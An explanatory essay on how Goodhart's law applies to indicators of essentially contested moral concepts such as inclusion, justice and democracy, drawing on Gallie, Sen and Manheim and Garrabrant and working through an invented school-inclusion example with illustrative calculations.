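# Goodhart failures in indicators of contested moral concepts

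## What are Goodhart's law and essentially contested concepts?

Goodhart's law is the claim that an indicator stops being a reliable guide once people set out to raise it. An indicator, or proxy, is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, called its target. The British economist Charles Goodhart had money and inflation in mind, and statistical offices publish inflation as a number. But governments, charities and companies also keep indicators of justice, dignity, democracy and inclusion, and people who care about these things disagree over what the words mean, even after long and well-informed argument. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such concepts essentially contested.

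Indicators of such concepts raise a difficulty that the monetary case does not. If a hospital reports shorter waiting times while its patients wait as long as before, anyone can show that the figures are wrong by timing the waits. But two observers can visit the same classrooms after a school system's inclusion score rises, agree on everything they see, and still disagree about whether the pupils are more included.

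### Goodhart's law and its wordings

In the early 1970s central banks began to target the quantity of money to control inflation. Each picked the measure of the money stock that had so far moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart’s law* (2018), a blog repost of a first-person account that appears to be Goodhart's own, says he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. The law comes from a talk he gave in 1975 at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference, a rather dry piece of econometrics according to Radix UK's *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*. In what he intended as a humorous aside, Goodhart proposed that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes".

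Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, explains that a regularity can be genuine and still collapse because it depended on the institutions in place when the data were collected. When a central bank starts to control one kind of deposit, it gives banks and their customers a reason to use another kind, and they didn't have that reason when the earlier data were collected.

Hoskin (1996), in *The ‘awful idea of accountability’*, restated Goodhart's law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". A year later, in *‘Improving ratings’*, a paper on the audit of British universities, the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the wording most people now know: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

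Goodhart's sentence and Strathern's make different claims. Goodhart's is about a regularity, meaning a relationship between two quantities observed in past data. Strathern's mentions only one quantity and does not specify what it was a good measure of. Goodhart also wrote "tend to", while Strathern's wording allows no exceptions, although exceptions are easy to find. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. The number of smallpox infections remains a good measure for a campaign to eradicate smallpox. In these cases the measured quantity is what people care about, or very nearly. Davies concludes that people should target the thing itself rather than quantities that merely seem related to it, as central banks now do with inflation.

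This advice is sensible for inflation, but it assumes that the people who set the target can say what it is meant to represent. Even Goodhart's narrower statement is awkward to apply to a concept like justice, because there are no agreed past scores for justice with which an indicator could have shown a regularity.

### The goal and the metric

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the usual formal treatment. A regulator, such as a ministry, a manager or the designer of a machine-learning system, steers a system with a set S of possible states. A goal G gives every state s a real number G(s) for how well that state serves what the regulator wants. A metric M gives every state another real number, M(s). The regulator does not know enough to act on G, so it acts only on M. In the simplest case, the regulator chooses a threshold c and permits only states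 where M(s) ≥ c.

Suppose a research funder keeps every department whose publication score M reaches a threshold c and closes the rest. The surviving departments all have a high M, but how well they meet the goal G depends on how M and G are related among them. That relation may differ from the one the funder saw before the closures.

Optimisation, in this setting, is selecting or changing states of the world so that the indicator rises. Manheim and Garrabrant speak of a Goodhart effect when optimisation makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. A broader term, proxy failure, covers any case in which optimising the indicator stops serving the target or harms it. They sort the causes into four types:

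- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise that separates it from the goal.
- Extremal: selection pushes the system into unusual states, where the relationship seen in ordinary states no longer holds.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals that differ from the regulator's, brings about the collapse.

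In all four, G is the true goal of one regulator, who uses the proxy M only because they cannot observe G(s) directly. The basic model does not include a second person who agrees with the regulator about every fact in state s but assigns that state a different value of G.

### Gallie's account of contested concepts

Gallie (1956) examines disagreements of that kind in *Essentially Contested Concepts*. If one person says a picture is painted in oil and another says tempera, they agree on how to use the words and can check who is right. If they disagree about whether it is a work of art, checking may not help, because they may disagree about what a work of art is. Gallie claims that some disputes of this second kind are more than confusion or a clash of tastes. Essentially contested concepts are those whose proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes about their proper uses" among the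 people who use them. Those people support their positions with respectable arguments and evidence, though no argument will settle the dispute.

He explains the idea with an invented championship in a game something like skittles. One team relies on the speed of the ball, another on direction, and others on height, swerve or spin. The title belongs to whichever team plays the game best, but there are no points, official judges or closing date. Supporters of the fast bowlers think speed is the point of the game and try to win over supporters of the other teams, who think the same of their own team's style. Yet every team gives some weight to every factor, since nobody can bowl with speed alone.

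From this case Gallie draws seven conditions, and he then tests them on real concepts, democracy at greatest length.

1. The concept is appraisive: to apply it is to credit something with a valued achievement. Gallie thought that "Is it democratic?" had become the main question about any major policy, efficiency and security apart.
2. The achievement is internally complex. Democracy takes in the power of a majority to choose and remove governments, the equality of all citizens in access to political office, and the continuous participation of citizens in political life.
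3. People can describe its worth in rival ways, by putting its parts in different orders of importance. Someone who ranks removable governments first and someone who ranks participation first will judge the same country differently. For social justice Gallie found just two descriptions in popular use. On one of them, justice means arrangements that give individuals what their merit has earned. On the other, people cooperate to provide what a worthwhile life requires, and distribute the products so that everyone who cooperates can have such a life.
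4. The concept is open, in that circumstances can change what counts as an achievement, in ways nobody can lay down beforehand. As Gallie puts it, "democratic targets will be raised or lowered as circumstances alter".
5. Each party knows that others contest its use of the concept, and has at least some appreciation of their criteria. People use "democracy" both to attack and to defend.
6. All the parties derive their use from an exemplar whose authority they accept. An exemplar is a case that everyone in the dispute recognises as an instance of the concept. For democracy Gallie allows a whole tradition of demands, revolts and reforms against inequality to play this part, and recalls how many different movements claim to draw on the French Revolution.
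7. It is at least plausible that continuing competition between the rival uses sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as circumstances allow. The fast bowlers might never have become so good had they not been trying to convert supporters of the straight bowlers.

Conditions one to five define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the exemplar and the benefits of competition to answer the objection that the parties may be using one word for different things. If one team wants to bowl fast and another wants to bowl straight, they may be playing different games and have no disagreement, but the shared exemplar makes it one game.

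Gallie admitted that his account fits its examples loosely. Of his political cases, he tests only democracy against the whole list of conditions; for social justice he mainly sets out the two rival descriptions. On the seventh condition, he wondered whether competition over "democracy" might inflame conflict more than it improves anybody's practice, and declined to predict. Pennanen (2021), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a dissertation on Gallie's paper and its reception, argues that the conditions fall into two groups, one about meaning and one about how speakers use words. In Pennanen's view, attempts to show that a special class of concepts has a contested structure have arguably failed, and these concepts stand apart because of how people use them to persuade one another within a reasonable disagreement. This correction changes little for the designer of an indicator. Whatever the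 source of the dispute, the designer faces several defensible readings and no accepted procedure for choosing among them, which is also why some critics accuse Gallie of relativism.

Gallie remarks that a quantitative system for awarding the championship title would be difficult, if not impossible, to operate, because no general principle can decide whether the fast team has carried on the exemplar's play better than the straight team has. If the organisers still introduced an indicator, such as a points table based on the speed of the ball, it would favour the supporters of speed however accurate it was. The other teams would soon have to choose between bowling faster and losing.

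Openness is also a problem for a points table. A formula applies the standard of achievement from the year it was written until somebody revises it, even if circumstances change and people reasonably come to expect more or less of a democracy. Goodhart's law makes people suspicious of anyone who moves a target, but on Gallie's account, competent use of the concept sometimes requires moving it.

### Concepts, conceptions and thick concepts

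Philosophers often describe these disputes by distinguishing a concept from a conception. The concept is what the parties share, and a conception is one detailed interpretation of it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the example of a father who tells his children not to treat others unfairly. The father has certain acts in mind, but he does not mean to forbid only those. He expects the children to apply the instruction to situations he never thought of, and he is ready to hear from one of them that something he had considered fair was unfair. He has appealed to the concept of fairness without specifying a conception of it. If he had told them to settle every hard case by asking which act produces the most happiness, he would have specified a conception.

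One conception of social justice is rewarding merit, and another is sharing the products of cooperation. An indicator needs a definite rule for assigning scores, and that rule will probably fit one conception better than another. For example, a statistic on income distribution will interest someone who thinks of justice as sharing, but someone who thinks of it as rewarding merit will first want to know who earned what.

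Many contested moral concepts are also thick, which means that people use them to describe and evaluate at once. Someone who calls an act cruel condemns it and also conveys, roughly, that somebody inflicted suffering or was indifferent to it, whereas someone who calls an act good praises it but conveys little about what sort of act it was. Wellbeing, dignity and inclusion are also thick. A concept can be thick without being essentially contested if its users mostly agree on how to apply it.

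Philosophers dispute whether the descriptive part of a concept like "cruelty" can be separated from the evaluative part. If it can, a statistician could measure the descriptive part without making a moral judgment. If it cannot, deciding which acts are cruel requires some sense of what is wrong with them, so choosing what to count is partly a moral choice, however careful the counting is.

### From a concept to a score

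The political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier distinguish four levels in measuring a disputed concept. The top level is the background concept, the whole range of meanings that people associate with a word. The second is the systematized concept, the explicit definition that a particular researcher or group adopts. The third consists of indicators, which are procedures for scoring cases, and the fourth is the scores. Researchers move down the levels by defining the concept, devising a scoring procedure and applying it. They also move back up, because odd scores may prompt them to refine the indicator, amend the definition, or even reconsider the background concept.

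Adcock and Collier ask readers to imagine that Mexico, before the governing party lost the presidency in 2000, receives 5 out of 10 on an indicator of democracy, and that someone objects to the score. The objector may mean that the score misrepresents democracy as the researchers defined it, say as competitive elections with broad political rights. That is a dispute about measurement, and evidence about Mexican elections is relevant to it. If the objector instead means that the definition omits something essential to democracy, such as economic equality, the dispute is about the concept, and better data on elections will not resolve it.

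They advise researchers to separate questions about measurement validity from arguments over the background concept. In their view, a measurement is valid when its scores can meaningfully be interpreted in terms of the systematized concept. Otherwise, whether an indicator is valid would depend on which meaning of the word someone used. They think the discussion of the background concept still matters, and they warn researchers against claiming that this concept obviously rules out everyone else's definition.

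This division of labour works well for a scholar who announces a definition and lets readers judge the results, but less well for a ministry that attaches money to the score. The schools or hospitals that receive the money will act on the indicator whether or not they accept the definition behind it, and their actions will affect the people they serve.

On this map, the ordinary analysis of Goodhart's law begins at the systematized concept. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the function G is a systematized concept that assigns a number to every state of the world, and M is the indicator. The model therefore assumes that somebody has already settled the dispute over the background concept or picked a side. A contested concept would have several candidates, G₁, G₂ and so on, one for each conception (assuming that each conception yields numbers at all, which its defenders may deny). The parties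 share no further function that could rank these candidates. The analyst therefore also lacks ground truth, meaning a score for the target that people accept as correct and that is independent of the indicator under test. By contrast, the central bankers of 1975 could see their regularity collapse because they could compare the figures for money with figures for incomes and prices.

### A school system that scores inclusion

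An invented example will make it easier to follow what happens next. A school authority wants its schools to be inclusive, and scores "inclusion" by the share of disabled pupils who learn in mainstream classes as opposed to special classes or special schools. Of its 1,000 disabled pupils, 600 do so, and the authority reports a score of 60 per cent. The four levels look like this:

| Level | In the school example |
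|---|---|
| Background concept | Inclusion, with all the readings that pupils, parents, teachers and officials give it |
| Systematized concept | Inclusion as placement: disabled pupils learn in the same classes as everyone else |
| Indicator | The share of disabled pupils who learn in mainstream classes |
| Score | 60 per cent |

Inclusion easily meets most of Gallie's conditions. Calling a school inclusive is praise. The achievement has several parts, including where pupils sit, what they learn, whether they take part in lessons and whether they have friends there. People who see inclusion as placement put sharing a classroom first, because they regard separate schooling as itself the wrong that inclusion was meant to end. Those who see it as participation care most that pupils take a real part in the learning and social life of the school, and they regard a shared classroom as at best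 a means to that. Both sides can point to the same exemplar, a girl whom the local school once turned away and who now learns there among friends with the help she needs.

Suppose the authority ties part of each school's budget to the indicator, and after five years the score has reached 80 per cent. This could have happened in several ways. Schools may have moved 200 pupils into mainstream classes, hired assistants and adapted the lessons for them. They may have moved the same 200 pupils and done nothing else, so that some of them spend the day at the back of the room with a separate worksheet. Or they may have moved nobody and registered another 1,000 mainstream pupils as disabled, since 1,600 out of 2,000 is also 80 per cent.

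M is the same in each case. A defender of inclusion as placement can regard the 200 pupils at the back of the room as incomplete progress, because they are no longer in a separate school. A defender of inclusion as participation may think that some of them were better included before they moved. The two can agree on every fact about those pupils' days, including who spoke to them at lunch, and the authority's figures will not show that either defender is mistaken.

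## What can it mean for an indicator to fail when its target is disputed?

After the hypothetical school authority's inclusion score rose from 60 to 80 per cent, the defenders of placement and the defenders of participation drew opposite conclusions from the same classrooms. Someone who says that the indicator failed could mean at least six different things, and the same reform is a failure on some of these readings and a success on others.

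### One correct conception

A realist about inclusion thinks that one conception of it is correct, whatever people believe. Suppose it is participation. Then a pupil who has moved to the back of a mainstream classroom with a separate worksheet may be no better included than before. In that case there is a gap between the score and the target, even if nobody can ever prove it to people who define inclusion as placement.

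The philosopher Christine Swanton argued in 1985 that realism is compatible with Gallie's account, although the two seem to conflict. On her reading, Steven Lukes, who applied Gallie's idea to the concept of power, claimed that no conception of a contested concept is the best one, whereas Gallie claimed only that nobody is in a position to know which one is best. Pennanen, whose dissertation follows this debate, explains that a statement can be true without anyone having the right to assert it. For example, a particular person committed an unsolved murder, even if nobody is justified in saying who it was.

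The political philosopher Andrew Mason thinks one conception may have the strongest reasons behind it and people may still be reasonable, though mistaken, to reject it. He compares these people to scientists choosing between two theories at a time when either choice is reasonable. He recognizes that it is odd to claim both that reasoning has justified a conclusion and that people can reasonably reject it.

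Realism has the advantage of fitting the way people argue. A mother who complains about the worksheet means that the school is failing her son, and that anyone who thinks otherwise is wrong. She doesn't mean that he is badly off relative to her own conception of inclusion.

But realism gives the authority no way to find out whether its indicator has failed. It also makes it harder to understand why the dispute persists. The epistemologist Richard Feldman holds that a body of evidence justifies at most one attitude towards any claim. If he is right and both sides have the same evidence about the classrooms, at least one side is being unreasonable. Thomas Kelly describes an alternative view, on which evidence supports a conclusion only against a background of other beliefs, and more than one set of starting beliefs can be rational. This would explain how both sides can be reasonable, but it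 would not help anyone work out which is right.

### Failure relative to a conception

An analyst can avoid deciding which conception is correct by stating which one each judgment uses. Moving 200 pupils into mainstream classes was a success if inclusion means placement, but it may have failed if inclusion means participation, depending on what happened in the lessons. Adcock and Collier judge the validity of a measurement in much the same way.

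The advantage is that evidence can then settle the question. Researchers can observe lessons and ask pupils whom they eat lunch with. A defender of placement and a defender of participation could run the study together and agree on its results.

An authority can usually avoid admitting a failure of this kind by waiting for the results and then adopting a conception on which they were good. Karklina (2022) describes a similar temptation in human rights law. When critics call the concept of human dignity incurably vague, its defenders may be tempted to reply that dignity is essentially contested, because this relieves the pressure to define it. Karklina warns that the reply has serious implications for the hope that dignity can be a universal standard. A judge, for example, has to rule on whether a prisoner's treatment violated his dignity even when different conceptions of dignity give different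 answers.

An authority could announce its conception in advance so that it can't switch later. That would make its claims testable, but it wouldn't give anyone else a reason to accept that conception.

### The charge of relativism

If success is always relative to a conception, then perhaps any conception is as good as any other. Clarke and Gray both argued in the 1970s that essential contestability leads to this conclusion. Clarke aimed his argument mainly at Lukes, though he drew conclusions about essential contestability in general. Gray criticised both Lukes and Gallie.

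Barry Clarke posed a dilemma about conceptual disputes. If a dispute reflects a struggle between social groups, people are really contesting something in society and not the concept, and calling one conception superior means only that its supporters have won. If the dispute comes from the concept itself, Clarke thought, any idiosyncratic use is as valid as any other. An official who defined inclusion as the number of wheelchair ramps per pupil would then be as right as anyone else.

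Lukes claimed that power is essentially contested, because conceptions of it come from rival moral perspectives, but he also claimed that his own conception was superior. John Gray pointed out that Lukes defended it by showing that it took account of features of social life that the others neglected. If such facts can show a conception to be inadequate, reason can help to settle the dispute. If reason can't help, because the parties' frameworks share no standards, it is hard to see why they are disagreeing about power at all, and they may just be talking about different things. Gray concluded that strong versions of the essential contestability thesis end in sceptical nihilism.

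Swanton replies that a contest can rule out poor conceptions without identifying the best one. Even if no conception is best, or none that anyone can recognise, some may be better than others. The definition by ramps would be ruled out because it ignores whether the pupils ever meet anyone. According to another commentator, Michael Stokes, one conception can be better than another because it advances the same factors more successfully, or because it sacrifices none of the values that the other preserves.

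Gallie left room for comparisons like these, because he thought some uses of a contested concept, and some changes of use, are more rational than others. But his texts are unclear enough that Pennanen has changed his mind about whether Gallie was a relativist. In *After Essentially Contested Concepts* (2012), Pennanen argued that Gallie could be seen as committing himself to a problematic relativism. Nine years later, in his dissertation, he concluded that Gallie was a sceptic about finding the best conception, not a relativist. But he accepted Gray's objection to Lukes that two people can contest something only if they share some frame in which each can understand and assess the other's claims.

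The political scientists David Collier, Fernando Daniel Hidalgo and Andra Olivia Maciuceanu answered the charge of relativism differently in 2006. They find the worry reasonable if the purpose of analysing a concept is to prescribe one unambiguous meaning. But they doubt that the meanings of complex concepts are fixed, and they think Gallie's framework remains a benchmark for describing how such concepts change. The framework leads them to be humble about announcing what a concept really means and to try to keep the discussion reasoned.

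This is a fair answer on behalf of scholars who describe how people use a word, but a school authority prescribes a meaning by paying schools according to it. Swanton's reply is more useful to the authority, but it concerns which conceptions are better than others, and the authority needs to know whether the schools have got better or worse.

### Failure on every conception

People who disagree about what justice is can still agree that one state of affairs is less just than another. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for the abolition of slavery. In *Reason and Justice*, Sen (2016) imagines that Smith would have wanted a larger role for markets after abolition than Wollstonecraft thought ideal. They didn't have to resolve this to agree that slavery should end. *The Ideal and the Real*, a New Republic review of Sen's book on justice, adds that competing grand theories may overlap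 in such comparisons.

In an earlier lecture, *The Idea of Justice*, Sen (2008) compares the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with an alternative in which they all had it and every other problem remained. Neither country is perfectly just, but it would be strange to say that they are about equally just. Sen thinks we can see this without a picture of the perfectly just society, as we can judge a Picasso against a Dali without identifying the perfect painting.

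Such comparisons may yield only a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. Sen imagines a man called Ashraf who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Even after all the reasoning he is capable of, Ashraf may be unable to say that either result is at least as good as the other. He can still be sure that destroying all of Syria would be worse than destroying Nineveh.

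Sen calls an alternative optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other is better. Ashraf has two maximal choices and no optimal one, and he can reasonably take either. The gap in his ranking doesn't show that he stopped thinking too soon, although Sen allows that more information or thought would close some gaps.

Partial orderings suggest a strict standard for indicators. An indicator fails on every conception if optimising it leaves things worse than before on each conception that has a place in the dispute. This standard partly answers those critics of Sen who say that comparisons need criteria, and that only a full theory of justice can supply and rank them. If every party judges the result worse by its own criteria, the parties don't have to agree on a ranking.

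A calculation with invented numbers shows how the standard works. Suppose another school authority can score three parts of inclusion from 0 to 100: placement, participation and support (the help that disabled pupils receive). Each part starts at 50. A conception of inclusion is a set of three weights that add up to 1, and every party gives each part a weight from 0.2 to 0.6. The change in inclusion on a given conception is the sum of the changes in the three parts, each multiplied by its weight. The authority's indicator is the placement score alone.

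The authority considers three policies. Under policy A, schools move pupils into mainstream classes and adapt some of the lessons. Under policy B, they move more pupils, but the lessons and the help get worse. Under policy C, they close some special classes and dismiss most of the specialist staff. The three most extreme conceptions each give a weight of 0.6 to one part of inclusion and 0.2 to each of the others. Every other conception gives a result between theirs.

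| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in placement | +20 | +30 | +10 |
| Change in participation | +5 | −10 | −30 |
| Change in support | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Indicator afterwards | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Change in inclusion with 0.6 on placement | +13 | +14 | −6 |
| Change in inclusion with 0.6 on participation | +7 | −2 | −22 |
| Change in inclusion with 0.6 on support | +5 | −2 | −22 |

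The indicator rises under every policy. Policy A makes the schools more inclusive on every conception, by between 5 and 13 points. Policy C makes them less inclusive on every conception, and even the party that cares most about placement gets 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 − 0.2 × 30 = −6. If the correct conception is among these, a realist can show that policy C failed without knowing which one it is.

Policy B is still disputed, with results ranging from −2 to +14. Participation and support fall by the same amount, so the verdict depends only on the weight given to placement. Anyone who gives placement more than a quarter of the total weight will judge B an improvement, and anyone who gives it less will judge B a setback.

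The indicator ranks B first, then A, then C, and doing nothing last. On all the conceptions, A is better than doing nothing, and doing nothing is better than C. A and B are unranked, because A scores higher on most conceptions but B scores one point higher on the one that gives placement a weight of 0.6. In Sen's terms, A and B are both maximal and neither is optimal. The authority can defend choosing either of them, but if it follows its indicator and prefers C to doing nothing, it makes a mistake that every party can see.

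The standard's main weakness is that it counts too few bad results as failures. Suppose policy B had cut participation and support by 44 points each, from 50 to 6. The party that gives placement a weight of 0.6 would still record a gain of 0.4, so the standard would class the result as disputed. Most people would want to be able to say that something had gone badly wrong before the losses grew that large. The arithmetic also works only if everyone is willing to trade one part of inclusion against another. No set of weights can represent the view that separate schooling is a wrong that no amount of support can make up for.

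### Who decides which conceptions count?

The verdicts on B and C both depend on the limits of 0.2 and 0.6, which somebody chose. If a newcomer gave placement a weight of 0.8 and each of the other parts 0.1, policy C would raise inclusion by 2 points on that conception, so C would no longer be a failure on every conception. If instead everyone had to give placement at least 0.3, policy B would become an improvement on every party's conception.

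The problem gets worse if the authority can choose the parties to the dispute. It can then admit a conception of inclusion that gives placement a weight of 1 and ignores everything else, which is equivalent to the indicator. Any policy that raises the indicator improves inclusion under that conception, so no such policy can fail on every conception.

In Gallie's skittles championship, each team gives some weight to every factor, even though it puts one first. This is a reason to exclude a conception that ignores participation and support altogether, but it doesn't explain why the minimum should be 0.2 rather than 0.1. Gallie also remarked that every movement has a more or less lunatic fringe. In a comment on Gallie's essay, George Walford asked how Gallie could justify the word "lunatic" after denying that there are any objective standards independent of the groups.

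The best available answer to Walford's question is only partial. Pennanen ties the reasonable limits of a dispute to the views that its participants admit to it. William Connolly, a political theorist who defends essential contestability, thinks that shared reason and evidence can rule out some conceptions but cannot narrow them to one. So defenders of placement and defenders of participation can both reject the definition by ramps and explain why in terms they both accept, but neither group can rule out the other's conception in this way.

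Leaving the decision to the current participants also risks letting them exclude others. Bowker (2026), in *When I say essentially contested concept*, recommends that medical educators involve patients, trainees and dissenting clinicians in defining their profession's concepts. Schools would similarly involve disabled pupils and special-class teachers.

New participants can overturn even the most favourable result. Suppose some deaf pupils want a separate school where everyone uses sign language, and say they feel included only there. For them a rise in mainstream placement is a loss, so they might give it a weight of −0.2 and participation and support 0.6 each. On that conception, policy A makes things worse by one point. The authority could reply that this is no longer a conception of inclusion, but the pupils could reasonably ask who gave the authority the right to decide that.

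The verdict "Policy C failed" depends on an unstated choice about whose views count. An analyst can at least open that choice to dispute by writing instead that Policy C made things worse by the standards of everyone who gives placement less than three quarters of the weight.

### Cases that everyone accepts

One can test an indicator without any weights by checking it against cases on which the parties already agree. Lukes relied on such cases for power. People with very different theories of power all accept that a master has power over slaves. In the school example, both sides agree about the girl whom the local school once turned away and who now learns there among friends. On the exemplar-based reading, an indicator fails when it scores such cases wrongly.

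The placement score works well for the girl, since it rises when she moves from a special school to her local one. It works badly for the authority, where it rose from 60 to 80 per cent when another 1,000 mainstream pupils were registered as disabled. If registration brought those pupils no new help, defenders of placement and of participation will agree that nobody became more included. A standard that requires failure on every conception would not count this as a failure, because nothing got worse.

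Testing an indicator against agreed cases is attractive because people are often surer about particular cases than about any definition. It also meets Gray's demand that the parties have something in common. But agreed cases tend to be easy ones. The two sides disagree about the pupils at the back of the room, so an indicator can score every agreed case correctly while rewarding schools for something that half the parties consider harmful.

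It is also unclear how much the parties agree on when they agree on an exemplar. The philosopher Ernest Gellner complained that Gallie had quietly brought back an uncontested concept as the exemplar. If the girl's case contained a complete account of inclusion, the parties could settle their dispute by consulting it. If it is as complex as Gallie thought, they may accept it for different reasons, one side because she attends the local school and the other because she has friends there. Their agreement about her then doesn't help them judge a school that a child attends without having friends there. So a bad score on agreed cases is strong evidence that an indicator is flawed, but a good score is only weak evidence that it is sound.

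### An argument that ends too early

Bowker applies Gallie's point about the benefits of competition to medical education, and concludes that the field's long search for consensus definitions of its core concepts is largely misdirected. The competition has no agreed way to decide a winner, "and that is not a defect". If this is right, an indicator can fail by ending an argument that should have continued, regardless of its effect on pupils.

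Policy A could fail in this way. Suppose that after five years of rising scores, the authority stops inviting parents who care about participation to its meetings because the figures show that inclusion is going well. The schools have improved on every conception in the calculation. But the authority no longer hears from the people most likely to notice what goes wrong next, and nobody is still developing the idea of participation.

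The political theorist Michael Freeden uses the word "decontestation" for giving a contested concept a stable meaning within some framework of ideas. He doesn't consider this a fault, because people who make political decisions have to choose among possible meanings. If schools couldn't set a budget until the debate about inclusion ended, no money would ever be paid out. Norman Care, another commentator on Gallie, similarly argues that institutions need a "practical closure" of conceptual disputes, at least for a time.

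This objection is serious if the contest-based reading condemns every decision that settles a meaning. The reading is more plausible as a complaint about decisions that people can't easily reopen. Connolly points out that decision-makers can admit that their decision is contestable, and that doing so helps keep dissenting views alive after the vote. An authority that reviews its indicator every three years and publishes the objections to it closes the question less firmly than one that writes the formula into law.

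It also isn't clear that continued argument improves people's understanding of a contested concept. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron examined the dispute over the 2000 presidential election in Florida, in which both parties appealed to the rule of law. Some said it required the courts to hear every challenge, and others said it required the litigation to end. Waldron thought the participants came away with a richer understanding of the concept, despite the partisanship. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that how someone had voted was by far the best predictor of their opinion of the Supreme Court's decision. This suggests that many people learned very little from the argument, but it doesn't prove Waldron wrong, since a few may have learned a great deal.

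Some arguments also ought to end, and few people now regret that the dispute over whether justice permits slavery is closed. Anyone who objects that an indicator ended an argument too early therefore has to say why that argument was worth continuing, and the answer will usually depend on a view about what inclusion is.

### The measure as the definition

An operationalist holds that a concept means no more than the procedure for measuring it, so there can be no gap between an indicator and its target. If inclusion is measured by the share of disabled pupils in mainstream classes, then on this view a system that scores 80 per cent is by definition more inclusive than one that scores 60. In the calculation, this amounts to allowing only one conception, with a weight of 1 on placement, so policies A, B and C all succeed and B succeeds most.

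It is sensible to define some official terms by a fixed procedure. If a ministry's funding rules call a school "large" when it has more than 500 pupils, nobody worries about whether the rule captures what "large" really means. A fixed procedure also protects schools, because headteachers know what the authority will pay for and a minister can't reinterpret the word after a disappointing year.

But "inclusion" is a word of praise, unlike "large" in the funding rules. If the authority means only placement, it could call its score the mainstream placement rate, and on the operationalist's view nothing would be lost. The public would probably react differently to the two names, though. A parent who hears that mainstream placement is up by 20 points may well ask whether this was good for the children, but may think the authority has already answered that question if it reports that inclusion is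 up by 20 points. An authority that insists on the word "inclusion" is relying on the wider meaning that operationalists say the word doesn't have.

Operationalism also removes the dispute it was supposed to settle. If one authority measures placement and another measures participation, they have two different concepts, so they no longer disagree about inclusion. Gray drew the same consequence from frameworks that have nothing in common. Operationalism implies that a parent who protests that her son isn't really included has changed the subject, and that the authority that registered another 1,000 pupils as disabled, without changing their schooling, has made its schools more inclusive.

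## Do the four types of Goodhart failure presuppose a measurable target?

Manheim and Garrabrant describe four ways an indicator M can diverge from a goal G. There are three separate assumptions one could make about G: that it has a value in every state of the world, that the value is the same for everyone, and that somebody can observe it. Someone who objects that inclusion has no agreed meaning, and that there is therefore no G for M to diverge from, conflates these assumptions.

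Their model needs G to have a value in every state, but not the same value for everyone, because they define G as the goal of whichever regulator is acting. Two regulators can have different goals, and each can suffer a Goodhart failure by its own standards. Nobody has to observe G for a failure to occur, only to diagnose one, and the regulator in the model cannot observe it.

Assigning the goal to a single regulator works less well when the regulator is a group. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, notes that Goodhart and the social scientist Donald Campbell, who independently discovered a similar law, both assumed that the goal is coherent and understood. His counterexample is a committee whose members have different values, so there may be no metric that correlates positively with all of their goals.

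With two members, it is rare that no metric correlates positively with both conceptions. If the conceptions vary equally across schools, their sum correlates positively with both unless they are exact opposites. Finding no metric that correlates positively with every conception is more likely with three members. If they represent groups competing for shares of a fixed budget, what one group gains the others lose, so the three covariances with any metric add up to zero and cannot all be positive.

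Steiner, a more radical critic, denies that G exists. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of posts about AI systems that learn human values, he objects to comparing what such a system has learned with a person's "True Values". In the last post, *Goodhart: Endgame*, he explains that humans are physical systems without a fixed set of preferences, and that anyone who infers preferences from their behaviour first has to choose a model of them. He proposes comparing inferred values only with other inferred values. His proposal fits disputes about inclusion quite well, but comparing two conceptions doesn't show which is at fault.

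One could reply that assuming a true goal is a concession to optimists, since if optimising a proxy goes wrong even when a true goal exists, it is unlikely to go better when none does. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't explain what "goes wrong" means without G. Later typologies don't help. The one Mateusz presents in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* also starts from a relationship between two random variables. So the answer has to come from the four types themselves.

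### Noise for one party, inclusion for another

In the simplest model of regressional failure, M equals G plus random noise that has nothing to do with G. Suppose that both follow normal distributions with an average of zero. The expected value of G then rises in a straight line with M, and the slope is the covariance of G and M divided by the variance of M. Since the noise is unrelated to G, the covariance is just the variance of G. The variance of M is the variance of G plus the variance of the noise. So for a school with a score of m:

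E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(noise))

If both variances are 1, a school that scores 2 has an expected G of 1. The other point of its score is expected to be noise, because choosing schools for high scores also favours schools with high noise. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four effects, because nobody who optimises an inexact metric can avoid it.

Now suppose there are two conceptions of inclusion, placement (A) and participation (B). Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across schools, and their correlation is 0.5. The indicator, M, is A plus independent noise with a variance of 1. For schools that score 2, the expected value of A is 1, as before. The covariance of B and M is 0.5, so the expected value of B is 2 × 0.5 / 2 = 0.5.

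The two parties also disagree about what counts as noise. Statistically, A is half of B plus a remainder with a variance of 0.75. A defender of participation sees everything in the indicator that B does not predict as error, which has a variance of 1.75. Three sevenths of that variance comes from the remainder in A, which a defender of placement counts as inclusion.

The difference matters if the authority spends money on better measurement. Better training for the clerks who record where pupils learn could remove the noise, making M equal to A. A school that scores 2 would then have 2 on A, but its expected value on B would still be only 1.

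In this example, schools with higher scores are still better on average by both standards. Suppose instead that the correlation between A and B is −0.5, perhaps because schools pay for placement out of the budget for classroom help. A school that scores 2 then has an expected value of −0.5 on B, and stricter selection lowers that value further. The defenders of placement see an ordinary shortfall, while the defenders of participation see a loss as soon as the authority starts selecting. Such a loss cannot occur in the simple model with a single G, where the noise is independent of the goal.

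The calculation uses averages and variances, so it applies only to a conception of inclusion under which every school has a number and the differences between numbers are meaningful. People who can only rank schools by inclusion can still discover that the school with the top score is not the one they rank first, but they can't say how far it falls short.

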